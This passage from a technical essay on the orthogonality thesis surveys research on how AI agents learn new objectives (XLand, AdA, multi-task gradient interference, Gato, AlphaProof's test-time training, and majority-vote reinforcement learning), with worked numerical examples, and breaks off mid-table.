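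Meta-learning can make one goal require more relearning than another of equal difficulty, which is what an opponent of the strong form needs to show. But this handicap comes from the choice of training tasks. A designer who wanted an agent for the unfamiliar goal could train it on tasks resembling that goal, and an agent with the other goal would then be at a disadvantage. The handicap is therefore a much better objection to orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent must accept any goal it is given, than to orthogonality in design.

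A designer can only do this if suitable tasks exist. Beck and colleagues note that meta-learning is possible only when tasks share some structure. If a goal resembles no other task an agent could practise, the agent has to learn it from scratch.

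## Experiments: training on millions of generated tasks

Meta-learning helps most with objectives that resemble the training tasks, so a system meant for many objectives needs a great many training tasks. People can't write millions by hand, but a program can generate them by recombining a small set of parts. Researchers can hold back some combinations to test an agent on objectives that were not in its training. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) presents this approach as a way around a limitation of AlphaZero, which had to repeat its whole training for each new game.

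### Worlds, goals and opponents

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D playground where agents walk around and carry objects. Each task combines a world, a goal for every player, and up to two opponents or partners. The world is an arrangement of platforms and ramps with cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

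Goals consist of predicates, which are statements that are either true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding the purple sphere" or "the opponent can see me". There are about 200 of them. In the tests, a goal had up to three options, each with up to three predicates. The agent gets a point for every time step in which all the predicates of at least one option are true:

reward = max over options of [ min over the option's predicates of φ ]

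where φ is 1 for a true predicate and 0 for a false one. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or else to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. An empty-handed agent standing by the yellow sphere fails the first option. If it can see an empty-handed opponent, it satisfies the second and gets the point. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so no score can exceed 900. These ingredients allow more than 10¹⁸ different goals.

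The agent receives a first-person view and a coded description of its goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own score, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded. Since one set of weights takes any of these goals as input, XLand tests orthogonality at runtime fairly directly, at least for goals of this type.

### Choosing tasks the agent can learn from

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. XLand's training system therefore tests each candidate task first by having the agent and a player that acts at random each play it ten times. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores very well but usually beats the random player by some margin, and the random player scores poorly.

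In an example from Stooke and colleagues, an agent trains on a task only if it beats the random player by at least 2 points in all ten games and never scores more than 450. An agent that scored between 10 and 200 against a random player's 0 to 3 would train on the task. Once it could score 600, the system would stop offering that task. The thresholds also change during training, because the system trains several agents at once and replaces weaker ones with slightly altered copies of stronger ones.

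Without this automatic curriculum, the score that agents reached or exceeded on 90% of test tasks fell by about 65%. The first generations of agents also needed an artificial objective, which rewarded them for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. With neither this objective nor the curriculum, agents learned nothing useful.

The curriculum also restricts which goals the agent trains on. If the agent can't yet do better than random play at a goal, the system discards the task, and the goal stays out of training until the agent has learned enough from other tasks to make progress on it. The goals XLand uses for training are therefore less arbitrary than the ones its random generator produces.

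### Results on held-out games

According to DeepMind, each agent in the fifth and final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks across about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Stooke and colleagues report that each agent used eight TPUs and processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, 200 billion steps take 46 days and about 8,900 TPU-hours per agent.

The final agent earned at least one point in 95% of 11,746 held-out tasks. The rest, such as making an unwilling opponent hold an object, were impossible even for people. But one point out of 900 is a low bar. On a stricter scale, where 100% is the best score a mixture of earlier agents could get, its median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on 90% of the games.

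The agent could also play hide and seek and capture the flag, which it had never trained on. In another test, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. DeepMind cautions that such behaviours often look accidental, though they occur consistently.

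The experiment most relevant to orthogonality changed the agent's goal in the middle of a game. In 500 simple tasks, each with a single predicate as the goal and co-players that stood still, the agent did almost exactly as well after the switch as an agent that started with the new goal.

The agent's failures mostly came from unfamiliar surroundings or players. It fell into a chasm and stayed there, because no training world contained a place it couldn't escape from. It could build one ramp but not a series of them. When a co-player was following it, it failed to lead that player to a particular floor, although it only had to walk there.

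### Fine-tuning compared with starting over

Stooke and colleagues also measured what further training on a single task could achieve. They took a selection of hand-designed tasks and gave the XLand agent 100 million more steps on each, which took about 30 minutes. They gave a new agent with random weights the same amount of training.

| Agent | Average score as a share of the 900-point limit |
|---|---|
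| XLand agent, no training on the task | 39% |
| XLand agent after 100 million steps on the task | 77% |
| New agent after 100 million steps on the task | at least 9% |

The new agent scored zero in most of the tasks. The XLand agent even learned to lead the follower to the right floor. At the rates above, the extra training used about 4.4 chip-hours per task, a two-thousandth of what the original training used, and nobody tuned any settings for it.

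This is strong evidence that broad training lets an agent learn later objectives in fewer steps, but it doesn't show how many fewer. The experiment compared skill after a fixed amount of training, and nobody measured how long a new agent would need to reach 77%. If it needed 1 billion steps, the savings would make up for the 200 billion steps of general training after about 220 tasks; if it needed 10 billion, after about 20. The new agent also trained without the automatic curriculum and the artificial objective that had helped XLand's first agents get started, so its failure may be partly due to a poor training method.

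### The Adaptive Agent

The 2021 agent was given its goal, and the rules of its world never changed. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) varied the rules as well. Its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, played in a version of XLand with "production rules", which replace certain arrangements of objects with new ones. The agent often can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

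AdA gets several attempts, called trials, at each task. A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. As in RL², the weights stay fixed during testing.

One of the test tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, asks the player to hold a black cube in a world that doesn't contain one. Two hidden rules apply. With objects chosen here for illustration, they might be:

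near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid) → black cube

near(yellow sphere, black pyramid) → nothing

Each rule removes the two objects that triggered it. Since there is only one yellow sphere, trying the wrong pair makes the task impossible until the next trial. In 30-second trials, a successful run could go like this:

| Trial | What the agent does | What happens | Seconds with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
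| 1 | carries the sphere to the black pyramid | both disappear | 0 |
| 2 | carries the sphere to the purple pyramid | the black cube appears, and the agent picks it up | 8 |
| 3 | goes straight to the purple pyramid by a shorter route | the cube appears sooner | 18 |

In its first one or two trials, AdA tried different combinations and found either the solution or the dead end. It then collected the right objects more efficiently, and by the end of the eighth trial, after at most about five minutes, it scored nearly as well as a version fine-tuned on the test tasks.

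The project also included four tasks with the same goal, world, objects and number of hidden rules. In one, the agent only has to bring together two objects of the same colour. In another, it has to trigger three rules, and a third contains two dead ends. Bauer and colleagues note that AdA can't tell the four apart at first. A fixed heuristic for that goal would therefore fail on some of them, so the agent has to work out a new one each time.

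### What made fast adaptation possible

AdA's memory was a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, which could look back over about 1,800 steps, or six trials of the maximum length. An ordinary recurrent network of the same total size adapted much less well. Longer memories improved the results, but training limited the gains. Agents trained on at most six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with a longer memory, kept improving for more than half an hour.

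Bauer and colleagues tested two automatic curricula, and both clearly beat training on random tasks. The better one kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent's predictions of its future reward were still wrong in the last trial. It used the last trial because errors after several attempts suggest that the agent still has something to learn, while large errors in early trials may only mean that it is exploring.

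Larger networks adapted better, particularly on harder tasks and with more trials. But the largest, with 265 million parameters in its Transformer, did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It did better only when it began by imitating a smaller trained agent. When the networks had equal computation rather than equal experience, a medium-sized one with 57 million parameters did best.

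The variety of tasks also mattered. Agents trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion did better than agents limited to a pool of 200 million, and the gain was greater for the larger network. When every task took place in the same empty room, making the network larger eventually reduced its scores.

### Comparison with human players

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Each person first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls. Both AdA and the people improved over successive trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human median. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores.

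AdA couldn't solve everything the people could. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in AdA's training, and a human demonstration didn't help. AdA did solve a delicate assembly task that the people couldn't, probably because the task required very precise control.

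The comparison covers only adaptation to each task and leaves out earlier training. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps. Training it and its teacher took five weeks on 64 TPUs, or about 54,000 chip-hours. That is more chip-hours than AlphaZero used for chess, though AdA's chips were newer. The human players needed far less practice in XLand, but they already had a lifetime of experience with objects and tools.

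Two navigation tasks show how training can favour one goal over another. Both have a black cube down the left path and a yellow cube down the right, and they differ only in which cube the agent has to reach. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube, because it tended to go left. The goals look equally difficult, so this is a small example of the kind of difference in relearning that would be evidence against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. However, Bauer and colleagues suspect that training caused this bias, so different training tasks could presumably remove it, and a single demonstration corrected it.

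### Faster simulators and other worlds

DeepMind did not release XLand, and few university laboratories can afford five weeks on 64 TPUs. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *XLand-MiniGrid*, rebuilt XLand's system of goals and hidden rules in a two-dimensional grid world that anyone can use. It includes collections of up to three million sets of rules and can simulate tens of millions of steps per second on several GPUs. At 10 million steps per second, simulating AdA's 100 billion steps would take less than three hours, not counting the much larger computation needed to run and train the agent.

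In Nikulin and colleagues' experiments, both the goal and the rules were hidden, so the agent had to find out what earned a reward before it could get better at earning it. Their standard agent struggled even with the least varied collection of tasks, especially on new ones. A simulator that needs little compute is evidently not enough to produce AdA's abilities.

*Kinetix* (2024) extends open-ended training to physics-based control tasks. Like XLand's tasks, these depend on physics that people programmed. A video model that generates interactive worlds could offer more variety, because it learns how things move from footage. But XLand's program can check exactly whether the yellow sphere is near the pyramid. In a generated video, a grader has to judge this from the picture, so grading can again be unreliable.

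In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) treat AdA as representative of large general-purpose agents. They observe that large models increasingly adapt in ways that used to require specially designed training, and that it is hard to tell how much of this is genuine meta-learning without precise measures.

### How wide the goal spaces are

The goals in these experiments vary much less than the tasks do. Production rules allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks in AdA's version of XLand, but each goal is a single relation between two things, or its negation. With four relations, twelve kinds of object and one player, there can be at most 4 × 2 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 goals. AdA is therefore much better evidence about learning how a new world works than about learning to pursue a new kind of goal.

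The 2021 version has far more goals, but they all combine the same 200 or so predicates and share the same physics, body and controls. An agent that can find objects, carry them and keep track of other players already has most of the skills any of these goals requires. This fits Wentworth's claim that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. The agent coped easily when its goal changed in the middle of a game, but failed when the world contained a chasm.

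XLand's goal space excludes even a toy paperclip maximiser. Its predicates can express whether a purple pyramid is near the player, but not how many purple pyramids exist, so no goal can be to maximise their number. Goals also can't depend on the past, which rules out goals such as visiting every platform equally often.

The held-out games were new combinations of familiar predicates. For example, the agent had not trained on hide and seek, but it had trained on games in which it had to see the other player. A harder test would leave one relation, such as seeing, out of all training games and then measure how many steps the agent needed to learn goals that involve it.

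## Experiments: one network trained on many objectives

XLand's agents could switch goals because one network had trained on millions of tasks, but those tasks all shared the same physics and controls. Atari games have much less in common. Early Atari researchers used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, as AlphaZero's researchers did, but *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

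Training one network on many objectives at once might avoid retraining for each one. The main obstacle is negative transfer, in which learning one objective worsens performance or learning on another.

### How two objectives interfere

Training changes a network's weights in small steps. For each task, the gradient gives the direction in which a small step would improve that task fastest. Suppose a network has two weights and must learn two tasks. Task A's gradient is (0, 1), so A improves fastest if the second weight rises. Task B's gradient is (4, −3), so B improves fastest if the first weight rises and the second falls.

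The effect of a small step on a task is roughly proportional to the dot product of the step and the task's gradient. The dot product of the two gradients is 0 × 4 + 1 × (−3) = −3. Because this is negative, a small step in the direction that most improves either task harms the other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call such gradients conflicting.

The usual method adds the gradients, which gives a step of (4, −2). Its effect on B is 22 and its effect on A is −2, so A gets worse because B's gradient is five times as long as A's. If B's rewards were a fifth as large, its gradient would be (0.8, −0.6), the sum would be (0.8, 0.4), and both tasks would improve. Two gradients of equal length never add up to a step that harms either task, but with three or more tasks, a majority can still outweigh one.

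Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are not harmful by themselves, since the combined step still lowers the total loss. They expect harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the slope changes quickly along the step, because the task with the larger gradient then improves less than its gradient predicts and the other task worsens more.

Some conflicts arise because the network's input doesn't specify which objective applies. In the five-cell corridor, where the best move depends on which end has the reward, a network that receives only the cell number cannot learn both objectives. It can learn both if it also receives a label for the objective and has enough capacity to keep the two objectives separate.

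### Putting rewards on the same scale

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games whose scores differ greatly. The average return (total future reward) rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling.

Researchers had usually dealt with this by clipping every reward to between −1 and 1, but clipping changes the objective. If one target is worth 10 points and another 1,000, an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to prefer the second. PopArt instead keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ for each game and trains on

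normalised return = (return − μ) ÷ σ

As the agent improves, μ and σ change, which would make the value estimates it has already learned wrong. PopArt therefore adjusts the last layer of the value network each time they change. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network outputs 2, which represents 10 + 2 × 5 = 20 points. If μ rises to 15 and σ to 10, the adjusted output is 0.5, which still represents 20 points.

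These are the median scores across the 57 games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player.

| Rewards used in training | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned nothing in at least half the games. So differences in reward scale, which are unrelated to the games' difficulty, were enough to make joint training fail in those games.

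The PopArt agent trained on 11.4 billion frames, the same total as 57 separate DQN agents at 200 million each, and it outscored them. However, that frame count covers only one of the 24 agents that the team trained in parallel to tune the settings.

The agent received no label for the game, but it could identify the game from the screen. The same screen almost never requires two different objectives, so Atari is a fairly easy test of holding many objectives at once.

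### Removing the conflict from the gradients

Yu and colleagues change the direction of the gradients as well as their size. When a and b conflict, their method, PCGrad, removes the part of each that opposes the other:

a′ = a − (a · b ÷ |b|²) × b

In the two-weight example, A's gradient becomes (0.48, 0.64) and B's becomes (4, 0).

| Method | Combined step | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
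| Add the gradients | (4, −2) | −2 | +22 |
| Shrink B's gradient to A's length, then add | (0.8, 0.4) | +0.4 | +2 |
| Remove the conflicting parts, then add | (4.48, 0.64) | +0.64 | +16 |

On Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks, a single network using PCGrad to reduce interference between tasks learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a single network learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Separately trained agents eventually did as well as the network with PCGrad, but they needed about 2 million more steps of experience for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

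PCGrad can stop training too early when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If they are (0, 1) and (0, −5), for example, the projection removes both, even though the total could still improve. Yu and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice because gradient estimates are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and is guaranteed to converge only for two tasks. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025), McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that methods like PCGrad do not significantly outperform simple, well-regularised baselines.

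Developers can also avoid most of the conflict by training a specialist for each task and then training one network to imitate them all, which is called distillation. But they still have to train each specialist separately.

### Gato and the multi-game decision transformer

Two projects from 2022 took the imitation approach much further. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) introduced Gato, a Transformer with 1.2 billion weights that converts text, images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence. Gato learned 604 tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialist agents. Its training took about four days on 256 TPUs, or roughly 25,000 chip-hours, not counting the specialists' training.

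Gato scored at least half as well as the specialists in more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the human average in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Only about a fifth of Gato's training sequences came from Atari, so limited capacity or less Atari training could explain the gap as well as conflict between tasks could.

Reed and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on four tasks left out of its training. Broad training helped most with balancing a pole and with a robot assembly task. For an apple-collecting task, training on similar environments alone was enough. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with random weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the training data.

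The most relevant test of Gato changed the objective of a real robot arm. In every block-stacking recording Gato was trained on, the red block went on the blue one. The researchers then recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new objective. Much of what Gato had learned for one goal was evidently useful for another in the same setting, though it needed people to demonstrate the new goal.

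In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network of 200 million weights on recordings of DQN agents learning 41 Atari games. The recordings include a lot of bad play. To avoid copying it, the network predicts how many points are likely to follow, the program picks a high but plausible total, and the network chooses an action that fits that total. With the best and worst quarters of results left out, the network averaged 126% of the human level, compared with 101% for the recordings. Agents trained on a single game still did better.

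Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on five new games, using 1% of the recordings available for each. The fine-tuned network did better than a learner that started from scratch on the same data. But they did each training run only once, and both projects relied on recordings from agents that had already trained on the individual games.

### Whether larger networks remove the interference

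In Lee and colleagues' tests, networks trained to estimate values got worse at new games as they got larger. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) reversed this trend with a heavily regularised network, a loss that is less sensitive to reward scale, and a learned label for each task. Its networks had up to a billion weights and were trained without any expert recordings.

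The proportion of conflicting gradients fell as the networks grew. One network trained jointly on 20 tasks for a simulated humanoid needed about half as much experience as the best single-task learners and one-fortieth as many weight updates. Single-task learners stopped benefiting from growing beyond about 64 million weights, while the joint network was still improving beyond 250 million.

The learned labels also let the network handle some new objectives with very little additional experience. A simulated hand had learned to manipulate 85 shapes, and the researchers gave it 29 new ones. They froze all the weights, used about 300 steps of experience to find the best of the existing labels, and got a success rate of over 90%. However, the new tasks closely resembled the old ones.

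McLean and colleagues found that a plain network matched or beat three architectures designed for multi-task learning once it had as many weights. This suggests that some of the apparent conflict between tasks is a shortage of capacity. *MoEMB* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that convert text and images into lists of numbers, because the general models trailed the specialists even though the gradients of different tasks hardly conflicted. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that extra width mainly helps with tasks that are rare in training. If a network is too small, performance on an unusual objective would therefore tend to drop first, although a designer could give that objective a larger share of the training.

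The gains are uneven. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compares one agent trained on 26 Atari games with 26 agents trained on one game each. The single agent had a higher mean score but a slightly lower median, so large improvements in some games made up for small losses in others. A larger network doesn't always help. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) examined language models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and found worse interference between problems in a model with 7 billion weights than in one with 1.5 billion.

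### Mixing mathematics, code and other domains

Developers of language models face the same choice when they use reinforcement learning to improve several skills. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) gives average scores for models trained on different mixtures:

| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19 | 74 | 23 |
| Puzzles and code | 32 | 75 | 55 |
| Mathematics and code | 47 | 75 | 25 |
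| All three | 50 | 74 | 50 |

Adding mathematics to the training on puzzles and code raised the mathematics score by 18 points and lowered the puzzle score by 5. The model trained on all three had the highest average score, but not the highest score in every domain.

A small net effect can hide larger effects on individual problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The mixed model did better on 16, worse on 11 and the same on 3. If coin flips decided the 27 problems where the models differed, the split would be at least that uneven about 44% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that mixing helps, but it suggests that mixing did little overall harm.

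In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), however, mixed training did clearly worse than separate training in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and slightly worse in code. The order of training also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training on science and then mathematics made a model substantially worse at both, but mixing logic with science reduced the interference between them.

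Interference may be milder in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning compares a model's answers to the same question with one another, so what the answers have in common cancels out and only their differences change the weights. Each task therefore changes the weights less, which leaves less room for conflict with other tasks.

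Several recent projects nevertheless train specialists separately and then distil them into one student network. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists and *Motif 3* (2026) seven. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes four, explaining that joint training has to reconcile competing updates and that training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order. In this kind of distillation, the student writes its own answer to a mathematics problem, for example. The mathematics specialist then supplies the probability it would have given to each word or part of a word in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's.

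*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that a model distilled from six specialists retained 97.0% of their average improvement, compared with 79.8% for the best earlier method. The six specialists all started from the same model, which makes combining them easier.

Other developers train on all the domains in one loop. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites the Nemotron 3 Nano model as an example and notes that no domain is absent from training for long, which limits forgetting. However, this approach takes more engineering, because one system has to run many graders and environments together.

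### Learning one objective after another

When an agent learns objectives one after another, the updates for a new objective can overwrite what it learned for the old ones. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen quickly. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) tested a scheme that moved practice away from any task once the agent had "solved" it. Performance on the solved tasks collapsed, and the agent had to relearn them repeatedly.

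The amount of forgetting depends on the training method. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in two families of language models, with equal or better results on the new task. They attribute this to training the model on its own answers, which keeps its behavior close to what it was before. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that one small model forgot more with supervised training but learned the new task faster.

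According to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), mixing in data from a model's original training, known as replay, also greatly reduces forgetting, even with large, fast updates. A language model can generate approximate replay data itself, so its developers don't always need to keep the original data.

Loss of plasticity is a more serious problem for the reply from learning. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a forerunner of their 2024 *Nature* paper, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks. Across many architectures and training methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks. A learning algorithm that starts from weights already trained on many objectives may therefore get worse at producing heuristics for new ones.

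*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms of plasticity loss: units that stop responding to any input, weights that grow too large, and internal features that become redundant. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least-used units after every example, and it appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

Loss of plasticity may also be less of a problem outside the laboratory. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, and that networks can keep their plasticity when tasks change gradually. Training on more tasks also seems to help. When McLean and colleagues trained large networks on ten tasks, many units went dormant, but with 50 tasks almost none did.

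### What interference costs an agent

Someone who wants an agent for a single objective can avoid interference from other objectives by training a network on that objective alone, or by starting again from fresh weights. Negative transfer is therefore a problem with holding many objectives in one system at runtime. It doesn't make a system for any one of them harder to build, so it is not an objection to orthogonality in design.

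An agent can avoid interference even at runtime by storing separate networks. While training Solar Open 2, its developers kept all twelve specialists, each with 250 billion weights, in ordinary memory and loaded whichever one they needed onto the graphics chips. At two bytes per weight, the twelve specialists take up about 6 terabytes. This approach requires extra storage and loading time, and the specialists can't learn from one another.

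An agent with one final goal still needs many skills, and some combinations of skills interfere more than others. In the mixture experiments, training on code seemed to hold back performance on puzzles, while training on mathematics helped with code. An agent whose goal required both code and puzzles might therefore be slightly less capable than one whose goal required mathematics and code. Under Arbital's standard, though, this interference counts as part of the goal's difficulty.

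## Frontier systems: training again for a single problem

A network trained on hundreds of objectives will eventually be given a new one. Its developers could train it again, but today's language models can often take on a new objective without any change to their weights.

### From a prompt to new weights

The method that takes the least compute is to describe the objective in the prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples. Only the model's input changes, so this resembles how an RL² agent adapts through its hidden state alone.

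A reasoning model can also write out thousands of words of working before it answers. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can try an approach, find a mistake and try something else. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes Aletheia, an agent that uses Google's Gemini Deep Think to draft a solution, check it, correct the errors and repeat. Aletheia went through about 700 problems listed as open in a database of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It solved four by itself and found existing solutions to nine others in obscure papers.

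Search with a checker takes more computation, because it makes many attempts and a separate program scores each one. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model rewrite candidate programs and keeps the ones that score well. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8.

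The most expensive method is test-time training, which updates the weights on the problem at hand.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the instructions and examples that the model reads | the weights |
| Longer reasoning | the working that the model has written so far | the weights |
| Search with a checker | the stored attempts and their scores | the weights and the checker |
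| Test-time training | the weights, and often the stored attempts too | the learning algorithm and the source of reward |

### AlphaProof and its variants

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, proves theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. The network suggests the next step and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. Each step lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

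Its general training used about 80 million formal statements, which another model had produced from about a million ordinary maths problems. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because even a wrong one gives AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. For a theorem that is still too hard after all this, Chen and Jiang describe a further round of training on that theorem alone:

1. A language model writes a large set of variants of the theorem, some simpler, some more general and some merely analogous.
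2. AlphaProof, starting from its general weights, tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful proofs more likely.
4. The updated network tries again, and the cycle continues until it proves the original or runs out of time.

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, which is much easier than any Olympiad problem. One variant might ask only for divisibility by 2, which is part of the original proof. Others might state that n⁵ − n is always divisible by 30, or that n⁴ − n is always divisible by 4. The last is false, since 2⁴ − 2 = 14, but disproving it is still practice. Without variants, a learner that never finds a proof never gets a reward, and MuZero failed at Montezuma's Revenge for the same reason.

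AlphaProof used this procedure during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. The systems needed minutes for one problem and up to three days for the others, while human contestants get nine hours for all six. People had to translate the problems into Lean by hand. Chen and Jiang write that training again for a single problem often finds proofs that the general network could not find in days of searching.

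AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest in the contest, which only 5 of 609 contestants solved. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, although people found both easier. So by Arbital's standard, the difficulty of the goals doesn't explain which ones AlphaProof could reach. This pattern may be peculiar to AlphaProof.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) lists AlphaProof's reported budget as 80,000 TPU-days for general reinforcement learning and 500 TPU-days per problem for test-time training. Chen and Jiang mention only "several TPU-days" per problem, so the usual amount is uncertain. At 500 TPU-days, training for one theorem takes 12,000 TPU-hours, over a quarter of what AlphaZero used to learn chess, and on much newer chips. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) ran a later version of AlphaProof with search alone, using about 0.8 TPU-hours per attempt in the larger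 of two settings. At that rate, 12,000 TPU-hours would be enough for about 15,000 attempts.

### Puzzles with a few examples

Test-time training also did well on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so each is a small new objective.

A few pairs are very little to train on, but a program can make many exercises from them. If a puzzle has three pairs, the program can hide each output in turn and train the network to predict it from the other two pairs, which gives three exercises. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives many more.

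*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) applied test-time training to ARC and combined it with another team's method in a joint submission. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) reports the gains from search and training separately. Answering transformed copies of a puzzle and taking a vote multiplied accuracy on unpublished puzzles by 2.6 without changing the weights. Fine-tuning on each puzzle multiplied it by a further 3. In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to improve at tasks outside their pretraining.

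### Training on a majority vote

ARC's example pairs include the right answers, and Lean can check a proof. Many objectives offer nothing comparable. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method that trains a language model on questions without an answer key by rewarding agreement. *TTVS* (2026) states the rule as

y* = the most common answer among N attempts

reward = 1 if an attempt's answer is y*, and 0 otherwise

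If five of eight attempts give the answer 42, two give 17 and one gives 9, the first five each get a point, and training makes similar attempts more likely. *TTRL* reports that a model trained this way can outscore the majority vote it learned from and does about as well as one trained on the true answers.

But suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer wins a vote among 3 attempts about 65% of the time, and a vote among 63 attempts about 95% of the time. Extra attempts reduce random error but don't correct the model's bias toward the wrong answer. According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, there is no general way to detect this bias without outside supervision. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) adds that voting can amplify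 noise when no answer has much support.

Majority-vote training therefore works best on objectives the model is already fairly good at. On an unfamiliar objective, where most early attempts are wrong, it could easily make the model worse. It also needs answers that a program can compare, so it's not much use for writing a factory plan.

### Training for one discovery

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight language model gpt-oss-120b on one research problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, works only on problems with a graded score, such as the running time of a program.

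In each of 50 rounds, the program chooses eight starting points from its stored solutions and has the model generate 64 attempts from each. It scores all 512 attempts, then updates the model's weights. It chooses starting points by a rule like AlphaZero's, but judges each by the best result it led to, not the average result.

The training objective also favours the best result. Leaving out a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, each attempt's influence on the update is

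influence = e^(β × reward) ÷ (average of e^(β × reward) over the group) − 1

Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, and β is 2. Their influences are −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60. A method that compared each score with the average would use −1, 0 and +1, so the middle attempt would have no influence. TTT-Discover makes attempts like it less likely, because a decent solution is useless to someone who wants a record.

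A training run costs about $500. For comparison, the same model made 25,600 independent attempts without any updates, as many as in a run.

| Problem | Better if | Best earlier result | No updates | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
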